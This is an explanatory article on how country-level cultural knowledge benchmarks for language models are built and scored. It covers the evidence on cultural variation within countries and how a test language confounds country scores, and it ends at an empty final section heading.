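# What country-level cultural benchmarks for language models miss within countries: regions, minority languages and dialects

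## What is a country-level cultural benchmark, and how is it built?

A country-level cultural benchmark is a set of questions used to score a large language model's knowledge of customs, norms or daily life separately for each country. The questions cover topics such as what people eat at a wedding, when offices close and which gifts give offence. Like other benchmarks in artificial intelligence research, it has fixed tasks and a scoring rule so that researchers can compare models. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of writing, most of it in English. The results usually appear in a table with a row for each model and a column for each country, which might show that a model does better on Spain than on Algeria.

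### From one question to a country score

*Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional customs in India, includes a question about what people "in your region" typically give the child or parent at a baby-naming ceremony or first birthday. Changing "in your region" to "in your country" would make the question suitable for a country-level benchmark, though the benchmark's builders would still have to make several choices before they could turn it into a percentage.

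The question writer decides what is worth asking, and here the writer assumes that families hold naming ceremonies and that guests bring presents. The builders must also choose a language. Many countries have dozens, but a benchmark normally uses one to represent the country. This primary language is usually the official or most widely used one. The builders are therefore testing a country-language pair, such as India in Hindi or Ethiopia in Amharic, even when the results table lists only the country.

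The builders then recruit annotators, who write, answer or label items. Suppose five annotators answer the gift question, and three say clothes, one says money and one says gold jewellery. The builders can accept only the majority's reply or all three replies. An answer that the benchmark counts as correct is called a gold answer, and it is usually one that several annotators gave. A model that replies "money" scores nothing if clothes is the only gold answer, but earns the point if any annotator's reply is accepted. A country score is the share of points earned over many such items, so it depends on all of these choices.

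### BLEnD: the same 500 questions in 16 places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 countries and three regions within countries (West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria). It uses 13 languages, from English and Spanish to Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese, which represents West Java.

At least two native annotators per country or region wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sports, family, education, work life, and holidays with other leisure. The guidelines told them to avoid textbook facts, stereotypes and yes-or-no questions, and to aim for short, concrete answers. For example, they were to ask what time people tend to leave work, rather than whether people leave at half past five. The team then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, for instance because it contained a local proper name. This left 500 templates, 105 of them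 on food and 63 on family, with the words "your country" as a slot for the name of the place. The benchmark uses the same 500 questions for every place, which makes the columns comparable, but a custom without a counterpart elsewhere can enter the test only as an answer, not as the subject of a question.

Native speakers translated the templates into the local language for every place except the United States and the United Kingdom. The other 14 places therefore have both an English and a local-language version, while these two have only the English one, for a total of 15,000 short-answer questions.

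Five annotators from each place answered each question. The team looked for native speakers who came from the place and had spent more than half their lives there, but could not fully meet this condition for North Korea. For eight countries, it recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and divided the questions among 40 people (Indonesia) to 119 (the United Kingdom). Crowdsourcing platforms could not supply annotators for the other eight places, including South Korea, Algeria and Ethiopia, so the team approached five people directly for each, and the same five answered every question. The five Ethiopian annotators were all men under 40, and four had a master's degree. The five from Assam were all women. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes came from the same locality within a country.

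Each annotator could give up to three answers. If an annotator instead chose an option such as "I don't know", the team sought a replacement. One or two reviewers per country then deleted nonsensical replies, merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed", and counted the votes for each answer. Four annotators named kimchi as a common food in South Korean school cafeterias, and three named rice. All five Mexican annotators named tacos as a popular street food, while in Britain kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips received two votes each. Across the dataset, the most popular answer to a question received an average of 3.16 votes out of five, so nearly two annotators in five did not give it.

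From these votes the team built two tests with different ideas of a correct answer. In the short-answer test, a model receives each question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to act as a person from the place, and the two resulting scores are the basis of an average. A response earns the point if it contains any answer that any annotator gave, after software has reduced the words to their base forms so that a plural can match a singular. For a country or region c, the score under each prompt is

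S(c) = 100 × (questions with a matching response) ÷ (questions scored)

and the team ignores questions that three or more annotators could not answer. An answer with one vote counts for as much as an answer with five. That is generous to less common customs, as long as one of the five annotators happened to mention them.

The multiple-choice test is stricter, accepting only the answer with the most votes, and exists only in English. The three wrong options come from other places' answers to the same question, with no more than one from each. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to remove candidates too close in meaning to anything the target country's annotators had said, and to write filler options where too few candidates remained. They also dropped questions on which no answer had more than one vote, and those that annotators anywhere had marked as not applicable to their culture. Because one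 question can appear with many combinations of wrong options, this part of BLEnD has 37,557 items, out of about 52,600 in total.

When asked which language Ethiopian schools teach besides English, four annotators said Amharic and one said Oromo. A model can give either answer under the short-answer rule, but only Amharic is correct under the top-vote rule. The source of the wrong options also matters because the format tests whether a model can tell one place's typical answer from another's. West Java is a province of Indonesia, but the two have separate entries. The procedure that Myung and colleagues describe does not rule out using a West Javanese answer as a wrong option in a question about Indonesia, as long as no annotator for Indonesia gave a similar one.

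Short-answer scores, averaged over the models in the study, ran from 79% for the United States in English to 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic.

### XL-SafetyBench: taboos inside ordinary requests

BLEnD tests cultural knowledge with direct questions. The cultural half of *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) instead measures whether a model notices a local taboo that the user has not asked about. For example, a model fails if it recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where the flowers signify death, though the same advice would be harmless elsewhere. In one Turkish item, the user mentions a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye, as one detail of a larger request.

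The benchmark covers ten country-language pairs: the United States in English, France in French, Germany in German, Spain in Spanish, South Korea in Korean, Japan in Japanese, India in Hindi, Indonesia in Indonesian, Türkiye in Turkish and the United Arab Emirates in Arabic. Each pair has 20 "sensitivities", norms that an outsider might break without knowing it. Three come from each of five categories: symbolic taboos and gifts; food and hospitality; death and mourning; daily life and public conduct; and hierarchy and forms of address. The other five concern the law, such as rules on blasphemy or photography.

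A language model with web search proposed candidate sensitivities, in one round for long-standing customs and in another for recent controversies, and wrote a short query that violated each one. A second model checked them. Two native speakers per country then discarded invalid candidates and ranked the rest. For each remaining sensitivity, a model wrote longer scenarios that included the violation as a minor detail, another model checked that the scenarios were both natural and tricky, and the same two annotators chose the best five. With 20 sensitivities per country and five scenarios for each, there are 100 scenarios per country and 1,000 in total.

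The annotators had to be native speakers with at least 15 years' residence in the country, a bachelor's degree or higher, and expertise in a field such as law, linguistics, social science or computer science. Ten were co-authors of the paper and ten were freelancers. They rated each candidate norm from 1 to 5, with 5 for norms whose violation would strongly offend most of the population. The two annotators for each country agreed only moderately, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce). A taboo that only one region or religious community observes will tend to rate low on this scale, however seriously that community takes it, so the selection favours norms observed nationwide.

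There is no list of gold answers here. A judge model, GPT-5.2, reads each response and makes two yes-or-no decisions: whether the response engages with the scenario at all, and whether it recognises the sensitivity. The Cultural Sensitivity Rate follows from the two:

CSR = 100 × (relevant responses that recognise the sensitivity) ÷ (relevant responses)

Suppose a model answers 100 scenarios for India, 90 of its responses are relevant, and 45 of those mention the taboo. Its rate is 50%, because the ten irrelevant responses are excluded. Choi and colleagues chose this denominator so that failing to understand a scenario would not affect a model's cultural score. They also found that the judge's judgments matched those of human annotators on 87.6% of 350 responses from seven countries.

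### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Both benchmarks use a proxy for culture, an easily recorded trait such as nationality or language that stands in for it. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) did much to popularize the term in this field with *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, a survey of 90 papers from 2020 to 2024. None of the papers explicitly defined culture, so in practice the choice of data determined what each one measured. The survey distinguishes demographic proxies, which identify a group of people by region, language, religion, age or class, from semantic proxies, which identify a subject such as food, kinship or etiquette. A study of festivals in one country uses one of each, as does a BLEnD question about Mexican street food.

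Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as the demographic proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. The 17 may be a separate group or may already be included in the other two counts, so the total is either 89 or 55 papers, a majority in both cases. Adilazuarda and colleagues add that region and language are strongly correlated when the regions are countries, so switching from one to the other may give a paper much the same groups.

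*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from September 2026, reports that of 378 papers, 72.8% used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or other geographic region, and 5% used anything else. These numbers do not prove a shift from region to language since 2024, because the later survey drew mainly on one archive of computational linguistics, where language is the natural unit, and it covers translation and image datasets as well as tests of language models. Both surveys found that researchers rarely start from religion, class, caste or the difference between town and countryside.

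Research also covers some groups much more often than others. Among the papers in CultureMINE that used language to define groups and covered no more than ten of them, over half included English and about a third included Chinese. These papers covered 113 languages in total, but only nine appeared 20 or more times.

### Why builders choose countries

Benchmarks use countries as their unit partly because this makes recruitment easier. A research team can ask volunteers about their nationality, mother tongue and years of residence, and both benchmarks select annotators by criteria like these. Membership of a culture is much harder to establish with a form. Even with countries and large regions as the unit, the BLEnD team had to search by hand for annotators in half of its places, and a quota for every province would have multiplied the work.

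Some of the content in these benchmarks is also national. Blasphemy laws and limits on photography, which usually come from the state, make up a quarter of the sensitivities in XL-SafetyBench. Chinese annotators for BLEnD named the "five insurances and one fund", a standard package of social contributions, as the most important benefit that employers offer, and Mexican annotators named the national social security institute. For questions like these, a country is a better unit than a region or a language community. The baby-gift question is different because governments don't decide what guests bring.

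Country-level benchmarks are also useful to developers, who increasingly build models for particular countries. A developer who wants to know whether a product is ready for Indonesia, for example, can look at its score for Indonesia. Choi and colleagues chose their ten pairs partly for places with active local model development. They tested 27 country-specific models, including Japanese, Indian and Turkish ones, alongside ten global models to find out whether training on a region's language brings cultural awareness or only fluency.

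Countries are also easy to compare. Myung and colleagues present their shared question set as an advance on earlier datasets, which mostly covered one country or one language and so could not show whether a model served one population worse than another. Adilazuarda and colleagues call it sociologically problematic to measure other places against "Western" culture as if it were a single thing, but accept that doing so is useful for showing how underrepresented other cultures are in models. Social scientists have studied at length whether a nation is a sound unit of culture.

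### Knowledge, values and language skill

The word "cultural" covers several abilities, and a model may be better at some than at others. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish nine, and three of their distinctions matter most for interpreting a country-level score.

Cultural knowledge is the ability to recall and use facts about how a group lives. When asked on which holidays families reunite, four of BLEnD's annotators for Northern Nigeria named Eid and three named Christmas. A model shows cultural knowledge by naming either one. A value benchmark instead compares a model's answers to opinion questions, such as how important religion is, with a population's survey answers. A model could name every Nigerian holiday and still give opinions that few Nigerians share. Norm benchmarks, which are similar to both kinds, have the model judge whether a described action is acceptable in a given place.

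Models do not always use the cultural knowledge they have. Choi and colleagues gave ten leading models 200 short queries that were mainly about the breach of a norm, and then the 1,000 scenarios, which hid the same breaches inside larger tasks. Average recognition fell from 83.2% to 49.9%, and every model did worse on the scenarios. A model with a low Cultural Sensitivity Rate may therefore still know a good deal about the norms, and a high score on direct questions is weak evidence that a model will point out a breach unprompted.

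Language skill is harder to separate from cultural knowledge. The gift question is culture-specific, meaning that its answer depends on local knowledge. A culture-agnostic question, such as how many minutes there are in an hour, has the same answer everywhere. If a model gets a culture-agnostic question wrong in Hausa but right in English, the problem is its Hausa. If it gets the gift question wrong in Hausa, it may not know the custom, may have misread the question, or may have given a valid answer in a word form that the scoring software failed to match. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that such matching failures happen, even with software for each language that handles inflection. Their English versions of the same questions are a partial check. The Cultural Sensitivity Rate is another because it sets aside irrelevant responses, but it still counts a model as culturally unaware if the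 model understands a Hindi request well enough to answer it but misses the one phrase that carries the taboo.

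## How far do people in one country share a culture?

A benchmark that takes its gold answers from five people works only if most of their compatriots would answer similarly. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have long disagreed about how far people in one country share a culture. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of values. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar surveys, partly because some compare individuals and others compare averages.

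### Variation between and within countries

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is to bring a gift to a naming ceremony. Four people in country A answer 2, 4, 6 and 8, and four in country B answer 4, 6, 8 and 10. The country averages are 5 and 7, and the average of all eight answers is 6.

Variance is a measure of spread: the average squared distance from the mean. The eight answers have a variance of 6 around the overall mean. Within each country, the four answers have a variance of 5 around that country's own mean. Each country's mean lies one point from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is 1. The two parts add up to the total:

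total variance (6) = variance within countries (5) + variance between countries (1)

The between-country share is therefore one sixth, or about 17%. It would be 0% if both countries had the same average, and 100% if everyone within each country gave the same answer.

A country average can be very reliable even when this share is small. If the survey covered 1,000 people in each country and found the same spread of answers, the standard error of each average would be about 0.07 points, so chance could not explain a gap of two points. But knowing someone's country would still do little to help predict their answer. Guessing 6 for everybody would typically be wrong by 2.45 points, and guessing each person's country average would typically be wrong by 2.24. Country A has the lower average, but in six of the 16 possible pairs of one person from A and one from B, the person from A rates gifts at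 least as highly.

### Ethnic groups, occupations and countries

Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, applied this kind of split to 76 countries. They used the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which ask people about norms, attitudes and preferences, with data from 1981 to 2008. Many of the questions have answers with no natural average, such as "a good income" or "a safe job". The three economists therefore measured variation by the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. If a share w of the population gives each answer, that chance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. They then compared the chance in a whole population with the chance inside its groups, using an index from population genetics:

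F<sub>ST</sub> = (chance of disagreement overall − average chance within groups) ÷ (chance of disagreement overall)

Two people from the same country gave different answers 53% of the time on average, with a range from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Differences between ethnic groups made up only 1.2% of the variation within a country, while differences between countries made up 7.4% of the variation across all the countries. India had the highest share for ethnic groups, but even that was below 7.4%. The version that Desmet and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017 kept the main conclusion that people differ far more within ethnic groups than between them.

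A study of the United States supports the same conclusion. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg grouped Americans in 11 ways, including by religion, income, education and region, and found extremely small differences between the groups in surveys from 1972 to 2016.

Group membership can matter even when it explains only a small share of the differences in people's answers. In the 76-country study, ethnicity helped to predict the answers to 43% of questions after the economists allowed for age, sex, education and income. The figure was 67% in South Asia and 62% in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 17% in Latin America.

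A low index also does not rule out different gold answers. If 55% of one group bring clothes to a naming ceremony and 45% bring money, and the percentages are reversed in another group of the same size, the index is just 1%. Yet a benchmark that accepts only the most popular answer would need a different gold answer for each group. The index can also understate the difference between groups that have no answer in common. Desmet and colleagues give the example of a question with four possible answers, where one group splits evenly between two of them and the other splits evenly between the remaining two. The index is only 33% because each group is so divided internally. They checked their results with a second measure that does not have this weakness. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated across countries, so the small shares in these surveys are not a product of the formula.

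*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) found a larger share of the variation in values between countries, 16–21%. It pooled 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist whose 1980 book made national averages the standard way to compare cultures. The framework covers four values: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life), and unease about uncertainty. The data came from 32 countries and regions, with some neighbours, such as the Arab countries, merged into one unit.

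Each data point in this analysis was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes the differences among the people in a sample, so country would explain less of the variation among individuals than among these averages. Taras and colleagues report that Hofstede put the share of individual variation explained by country at 4.2%. The respondents also had 14 years of education on average, so they don't represent most countries' populations well.

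Occupation accounted for more of the variance in some values than country did. With only seven categories, from worker to top manager, it accounted for close to half of the variance in the acceptance of unequal power. For masculinity, it accounted for less than country did, 12.8% against 18.5%. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a builder a few blocks away.

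### Why regions still cluster by nation

Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, defended the nation as a unit for studying culture by comparing regions instead of people. They averaged each region's answers to 26 questions about values, including what parents should teach their children, and used a clustering program to group similar regions among 299 in 28 countries. They reasoned that if national culture is real, regions of the same country should be grouped together, and they mostly were. Sub-Saharan Africa was a hard test because colonial powers had drawn its borders with little regard for language or custom. Even there, 58 of 64 regions (90.6%) in seven countries were grouped with the other regions of their own country.

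The same answers to the gift survey can support both sides. Suppose researchers interview 100 people in each of many towns in countries A and B, and the towns within a country differ only by chance. Averaging the 100 answers from each town cuts the within-country variance from 5 to 0.05. The between-country variance is still 1, so its share of the total rises from 17% to 95%. Averaging would not remove lasting differences between towns, so if these contributed 0.5 of the original 5, the between-country share would be only 65%.

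Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, call this effect the "miracle of aggregation" and regard aggregation as the right way to study culture, which they define as a property of groups. They see much individual variation as noise around a nation's central tendency. They found that once people's values are averaged by town or region, nations account for most of the variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups add very little. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, trace much of the dispute to confusion between two research traditions, the study of how culture shapes individual minds and the study of how societies differ.

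Both sets of findings can therefore be true. Which one matters more depends on whether the benchmark is used to compare societies or to assess a chatbot, whose individual users may be far from the national average.

Regional averages can also hide differences between groups that live side by side. Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, points out that if two ethnic groups are equally common in both regions of a country, the regional averages will match however different the groups are. His own analysis used ethnolinguistic groups, with data from Afrobarometer, a survey programme covering 35 African countries in its 2014–15 round. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67.4%) clustered with others from their own country, compared with the 90.6% for regions.

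Countries varied widely in how far their groups clustered together. All nine groups in Botswana fell into one cluster, while Zambia's four groups were each in a different cluster. No more than three of Uganda's 14 groups shared a cluster. In Nigeria, the Hausa and the Yoruba clustered together, but the Igbo were in a different cluster.

Some of the gap between 67.4% and 90.6% may come from the choice of countries and questions, since Afrobarometer's questions are mainly about democracy and governance. But the gap is similar in the five countries that appear in both studies, where 63% of ethnolinguistic groups cluster by nation, compared with 87% of regions. Van Pinxteren also had to leave out groups with fewer than 50 respondents, so even this more detailed analysis omits the smallest communities.

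Regions within a country can differ culturally even when people cluster by nation. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* used answers from 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia and found that the regions differed along a scale from individualism to collectivism, much like the one that separates nations.

### Values, customs and knowledge

These studies mostly asked people about their own opinions rather than the customs that a cultural knowledge benchmark covers. Someone who thinks wedding gifts are a waste of money may still know what guests are expected to bring, and people who agree that family is important may eat different things at a family gathering.

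Taras and colleagues accept that their result may not apply to language, customs and artefacts, for which they write that country may be the best available proxy. They also exclude food tastes and traditions from the comparison between the two lawyers. They did not test how well country works as a proxy for these things, so the caveat limits their claim but is not evidence that customs follow borders.

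How much culture people in one country appear to share also depends on the questions asked. Desmet and colleagues dropped 74 survey questions about circumstances specific to one country, and BLEnD similarly excludes questions that could apply to only one place. Such questions may concern what a nation's people have in common. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025), which analysed answers from about 147,000 people in 88 countries, found large differences between countries in religious values and attitudes to sexuality but smaller ones in economic values.

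Neither the 7.4% nor the 16–21% is therefore the share of cultural knowledge that is national. Schools and labour law can make some facts uniform across a country, while crops, climate and religion can make food and festivals local. Measuring how much is national and how much is local requires asking people in several parts of a country about their customs, as *Common to Whom?* does in India.

### The anthropological objection

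Many anthropologists would object to this question. In 1992 Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson criticised picturing the world as a map of separate cultures, each with its own territory. That picture does not account well for migrants, refugees or people who live across a border, and it makes cultural difference within one locality look like an exception. Dividing the map into smaller pieces would not answer the objection, because each province would still be treated as having its own separate culture.

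*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to language models. It examines 20 benchmarks and identifies six recurring problems, including equating nation states with cultures and treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture. It argues that, for anthropologists, culture is something people do, dispute and change in particular situations, so a fixed list of facts misses much of it. It cites a similar critique, *Culture Is Not Trivia* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which argues that relying on nationality and rigid surveys oversimplifies identities that overlap and shift. Because AlKhamissi and colleagues chose their 20 benchmarks by hand for close reading, their analysis shows how these problems arise but not how common they are across the field.

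They propose that benchmark builders treat disagreement as data by recording where annotators differ and accepting more than one valid answer. Members of the communities concerned would help design and check the questions. A larger panel alone would not be enough, because it would give a more precise estimate of the majority answer, but the builders would still discard minority answers when they chose the gold answer.

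Defenders of the nation as a unit reply that borders matter because schools, laws and broadcasters are usually more alike within a country than across its borders. Taras and colleagues concede this point, although they argue against equating country with culture. Akaliyski and colleagues accept that people also belong to subcultures, but think these stay within the range of the national culture. The evidence from Africa fits that description well in Botswana but poorly in Zambia or Uganda.

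The nation is arguably one useful layer of culture among several. A family in Northern Nigeria may follow a national school curriculum, a religious calendar of festivals and a regional way of cooking. A country score then gives information about the national layer. The anthropologists' objection is strongest when a benchmark treats everything in the other layers as error.

### Disagreement among annotators

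Benchmarks contain some direct evidence on shared customs because several people answer each question. In BLEnD, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five, or 63%. This figure could overstate shared knowledge, because the team usually replaced annotators who answered "I don't know". Myung and colleagues counted about one such reply per question on average, from 0.42 in South Korea to 1.91 in Northern Nigeria, with more for sports and holidays than for other topics. The figure could also understate shared knowledge, because each annotator could list only three answers, and someone who left out tacos might still agree that they are a popular street food.

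Answers also overlapped across borders. The pairs with the most similar answers in BLEnD were Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. West Java is a province of Indonesia, but the other two pairs are separate countries that share a language and some history.

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied disagreement more directly. They recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States and showed them scenarios in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one scenario from their wider collection, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but custom requires waiting for the host. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The researchers collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios and measured agreement as the share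 of people who chose the more common option, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70.

Agreement was lowest when people judged scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this to earlier psychological research, which found that people notice more variety within their own group and rely on simpler ideas about unfamiliar groups. High agreement about a foreign country may therefore reflect a shared stereotype. This is a problem for benchmark builders, who often use agreement as a sign of quality, because the people best placed to know a custom may also be the most aware of its exceptions.

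In the same study, the country in which a scenario took place was the strongest predictor of whether participants chose to follow the custom, ahead of their own country. Age and gender had small effects that were not statistically significant. Language models' rate of following the custom also shifted more with country (7.8%) than with age (1%) or gender (0.7%).

These results are compatible with the low agreement at home, because people can expect Indian and British customs to differ and still disagree with their compatriots about what the custom at home requires. The comparison covers only two personal traits. Borah and colleagues did not vary religion, class, caste or ethnicity, which might divide people within a country more than age does. Each scenario also offered only two options and included a preference that a language model had written to clash with the custom, so the level of disagreement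 may differ from that in everyday life.

### Testing for a shared answer key

When people vote three to two on a question about a custom, the two may share the others' culture but not know the custom well, or they may come from a region with a different custom. Cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986, offers a way to tell these cases apart. It treats a set of questions as an exam for which the researcher has no answer key, and tests whether the pattern of agreement among respondents fits a single key.

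The basic model assumes that each person i knows the answer to a question with probability D<sub>i</sub>, known as their cultural competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. It also assumes that people answer independently and that a person's competence is the same for every question. Two people then give the same answer either because both know it or because a guess happens to match. The expected agreement between persons i and j is

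m<sub>ij</sub> = D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> + (1 − D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>) ÷ L

If one person has a competence of 0.8, another has 0.5 and each question has four options, they should agree on 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4, or 55%, of the questions. Researchers can also work backwards from agreement to competence. They subtract the agreement due to guessing from each pair's observed agreement, then use factor analysis to estimate everyone's competence. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain a pattern of correlations. If there is one answer key, a single dimension should explain most of the agreement. By a common rule of thumb, the first dimension should be at least three times as large as the second, and no competence score should be negative. The researchers can then infer the key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

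With two keys, the same people agree with each other on question after question, and a second dimension appears. Suppose Ana and Luis say "money" when three others say "clothes". If they also agree with each other, and differ from the rest, about wedding food, mourning and school holidays, the panel probably contains two groups with different customs. If the dissenters change from one question to the next, a better explanation is that people share one key but know it incompletely. The 3.16 votes in BLEnD are an average over separate questions, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

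Researchers could try such a test on the eight places in BLEnD where the same five people answered every question, so they could compare each pair of people across all the questions. The basic model would need some adaptation because it assumes that each person picks one answer from a fixed list, while BLEnD's annotators could give up to three in their own words.

A successful test would still apply only to the kinds of people on the panel. BLEnD's five Ethiopian annotators, all men under 40, could share one answer key even if older women in another region had a different one.

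## What does a score mean when each country has only one language?

Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score for Ethiopia in Amharic depends on both its knowledge of the country and its skill in the language. If a benchmark tests Ethiopia only in Amharic, and no other country in Amharic, then country and language are confounded. They always change together, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether a poor result comes from weak knowledge of Ethiopia or weak Amharic.

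### Splitting a score into parts

A model's score for country c in language l can be written as a sum of four parts:

S(c, l) = m + C(c) + L(l) + I(c, l)

The general level, m, is the model's average score over all countries and languages. The country effect, C, is how much better or worse the model does on questions about that country, whatever the language. The language effect, L, is how much better or worse it does in that language, whatever the subject. The interaction, I, is the additional effect of a particular country and language together. For example, a model that learned about Ethiopian weddings from Amharic websites might retrieve those facts more easily when a user asks in Amharic.

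Suppose a model scores 80 on country A in language a, and 40 on country B in language b. The difference is

40 = [C(A) − C(B)] + [L(a) − L(b)] + [I(A, a) − I(B, b)]

The model may have far less knowledge of country B, or it may have equal knowledge of both countries but be worse at language b. Any combination of these two effects that adds up to 40 fits the scores. Asking more questions makes the total more precise but does not separate the two effects. Adding more countries does not separate them either if each has its own language, as in XL-SafetyBench, whose ten countries have ten different languages.

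Comparing one country's scores in several languages cancels the country effect, which is the same in each score, and comparing several countries' scores in one language likewise cancels the language effect. Some interaction between country and language remains in either comparison, and measuring it requires testing two countries in the same two languages.

Suppose the model also scores 60 on country A in language b, and 50 on country B in language a. It then scores 20 points higher in language a than in language b on country A (80 − 60), but only 10 points higher on country B (50 − 40). The 10-point difference between these two gaps measures the interaction between country and language. Averaged over both languages, the model scores 70 on A and 45 on B, a country difference of 25 points. Averaged over both countries, it scores 65 in a and 50 in b, a language difference of 15 points. These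 two differences add up to the original 40 points. This arithmetic assumes that the questions and scoring are equivalent in all four combinations of country and language, which real benchmarks achieve only roughly.

### North and South Korea

BLEnD has a complete set of four for North and South Korea, in Korean and in English. These are the short-answer scores that Myung and colleagues report for GPT-4, the best model in their 2024 study:

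| GPT-4, short answers | South Korea | North Korea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Korean | 80.95% | 49.32% | 31.63 |
| In English | 69.68% | 46.62% | 23.06 |
| Korean minus English | 11.27 | 2.70 | 8.57 |

GPT-4 answered in Korean for both South Korea and North Korea, so poor Korean cannot explain the 31.63-point gap between its scores for the two countries. Most of the gap remains when it answers in English. A single score for "Korean culture" based only on the South Korean questions would be badly wrong about North Korea.

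The country effect may still reflect more than a lack of knowledge. The North Korean answer key may be less reliable because annotators were hard to find. The written language also differs somewhat between the two countries. For example, GPT-4 often answered food questions with the cold noodle dish *naengmyeon*, which North Koreans spell *raengmyon*. Reviewers examined 120 of its North Korean answers that the software had marked wrong. They found that 18.3% used wording exclusive to South Korea, another 12.5% reflected a different country's point of view, usually South Korea's, and 16.7% were refusals. Differences in spelling and vocabulary may therefore account for some of the 8.57-point interaction.

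The gap between countries that share a language is sometimes smaller. GPT-4's scores for Spain and Mexico were less than five points apart in both Spanish and English.

### Ethiopia: from 12% to 77%

BLEnD's lowest and highest averages, 12.18% for Ethiopia in Amharic and 79.22% for the United States in English, are 67 points apart. The English version of the Ethiopian questions makes it possible to divide most of this gap. For 15 of the models, leaving out Qwen1.5-14B and Aya-101, the averages work out as follows:

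- United States in English: 81.4%
- Ethiopia in English: 40.9%
- Ethiopia in Amharic: 12.7%

About 40 of the 69 points between the first and last figures therefore remain when both countries are tested in English. The other 28 appear when the Ethiopian questions are in Amharic instead. BLEnD has no Amharic questions about the United States, so it cannot show whether those 28 points reflect a general weakness in Amharic or a particular difficulty with Ethiopian questions in Amharic.

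GPT-4's mistakes suggest problems with both language and knowledge. In Amharic, it often repeated the question as its answer or produced long runs of repeated words, which are signs of weak language skill. It also answered most food questions with *injera*, the Ethiopian flatbread. Reviewers labelled 48% of the sampled Ethiopian answers stereotypical, the highest share for any place.

Automatic scoring also adds some error by rejecting valid answers. Reviewers judged whether the rejected answers applied to the general population, giving half credit to those that applied only in some contexts. GPT-4's rejected answers earned 27.9 out of 100 for Ethiopia and 82.5 for the United Kingdom. If these samples were typical, human scoring would raise GPT-4 from 26% to about 47% on Ethiopia and from 83% to about 97% on the United Kingdom. The gap between the two countries would narrow only from 57 points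 to about 50.

In SemEval-2026 Task 7, a research competition on everyday cultural knowledge, GPT-4.1 scored about 77% on Ethiopia. That seems to contradict BLEnD's 12%, but the competition's multiple-choice questions were in English. GPT-4 took BLEnD in all the relevant forms, so its scores can link the two results:

| Change | Ethiopian score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| From the average model to GPT-4, short answers in Amharic | 12.2% to 25.9% | 13.7 |
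| From Amharic to English, short answers | 25.9% to 46.0% | 20.1 |
| From short answers to multiple choice, in English | 46.0% to 66.5% | 20.6 |
| From GPT-4 in BLEnD to GPT-4.1 in SemEval-2026 | 66.5% to about 77% | about 10 |

Language and format together account for about 41 of the 65 points. The newer model accounts for at most 10, and part of that may come from differences between the two question sets. The size of each step also depends on the order in which the steps are taken. Newer models may have improved more in Amharic than in English, which an English test cannot measure.

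Guessing explains about half of the gap between the multiple-choice and short-answer scores. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, so if it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. A multiple-choice score of 66.5% then corresponds to knowing about 55% of the answers, compared with a score of 46% on the short-answer test.

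The remaining nine points could have several causes. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions without a typical answer, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. The mix of topics also changes, because each question can appear with many sets of wrong options. Food rises from 21% of the Ethiopian short-answer questions to 34% of the multiple-choice items, while family falls from 13% to under 2%. Models generally did worse on food than on work or education, so this change probably made the multiple-choice test harder.

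These choices also affect the comparison between countries. GPT-4 scored 57 points higher on the United States than on Ethiopia with short answers in each country's own language, 37 points higher with short answers in English, and 27 points higher with multiple choice in English. The order of the countries was much more stable. Across all 16 places, average scores on the two English tests had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A benchmark can therefore be fairly reliable for identifying the countries a model knows least about but give a poor idea of how large the gaps are.

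GPT-4 scored 11 points higher on Spain in Spanish than in English, and eight points higher on Northern Nigeria in Hausa. But it scored five points lower on Assam in Assamese and 20 points lower on Ethiopia in Amharic. Using a local language may help the model recall local knowledge, but the model may also understand that language less well than English.

### Correcting for language skill

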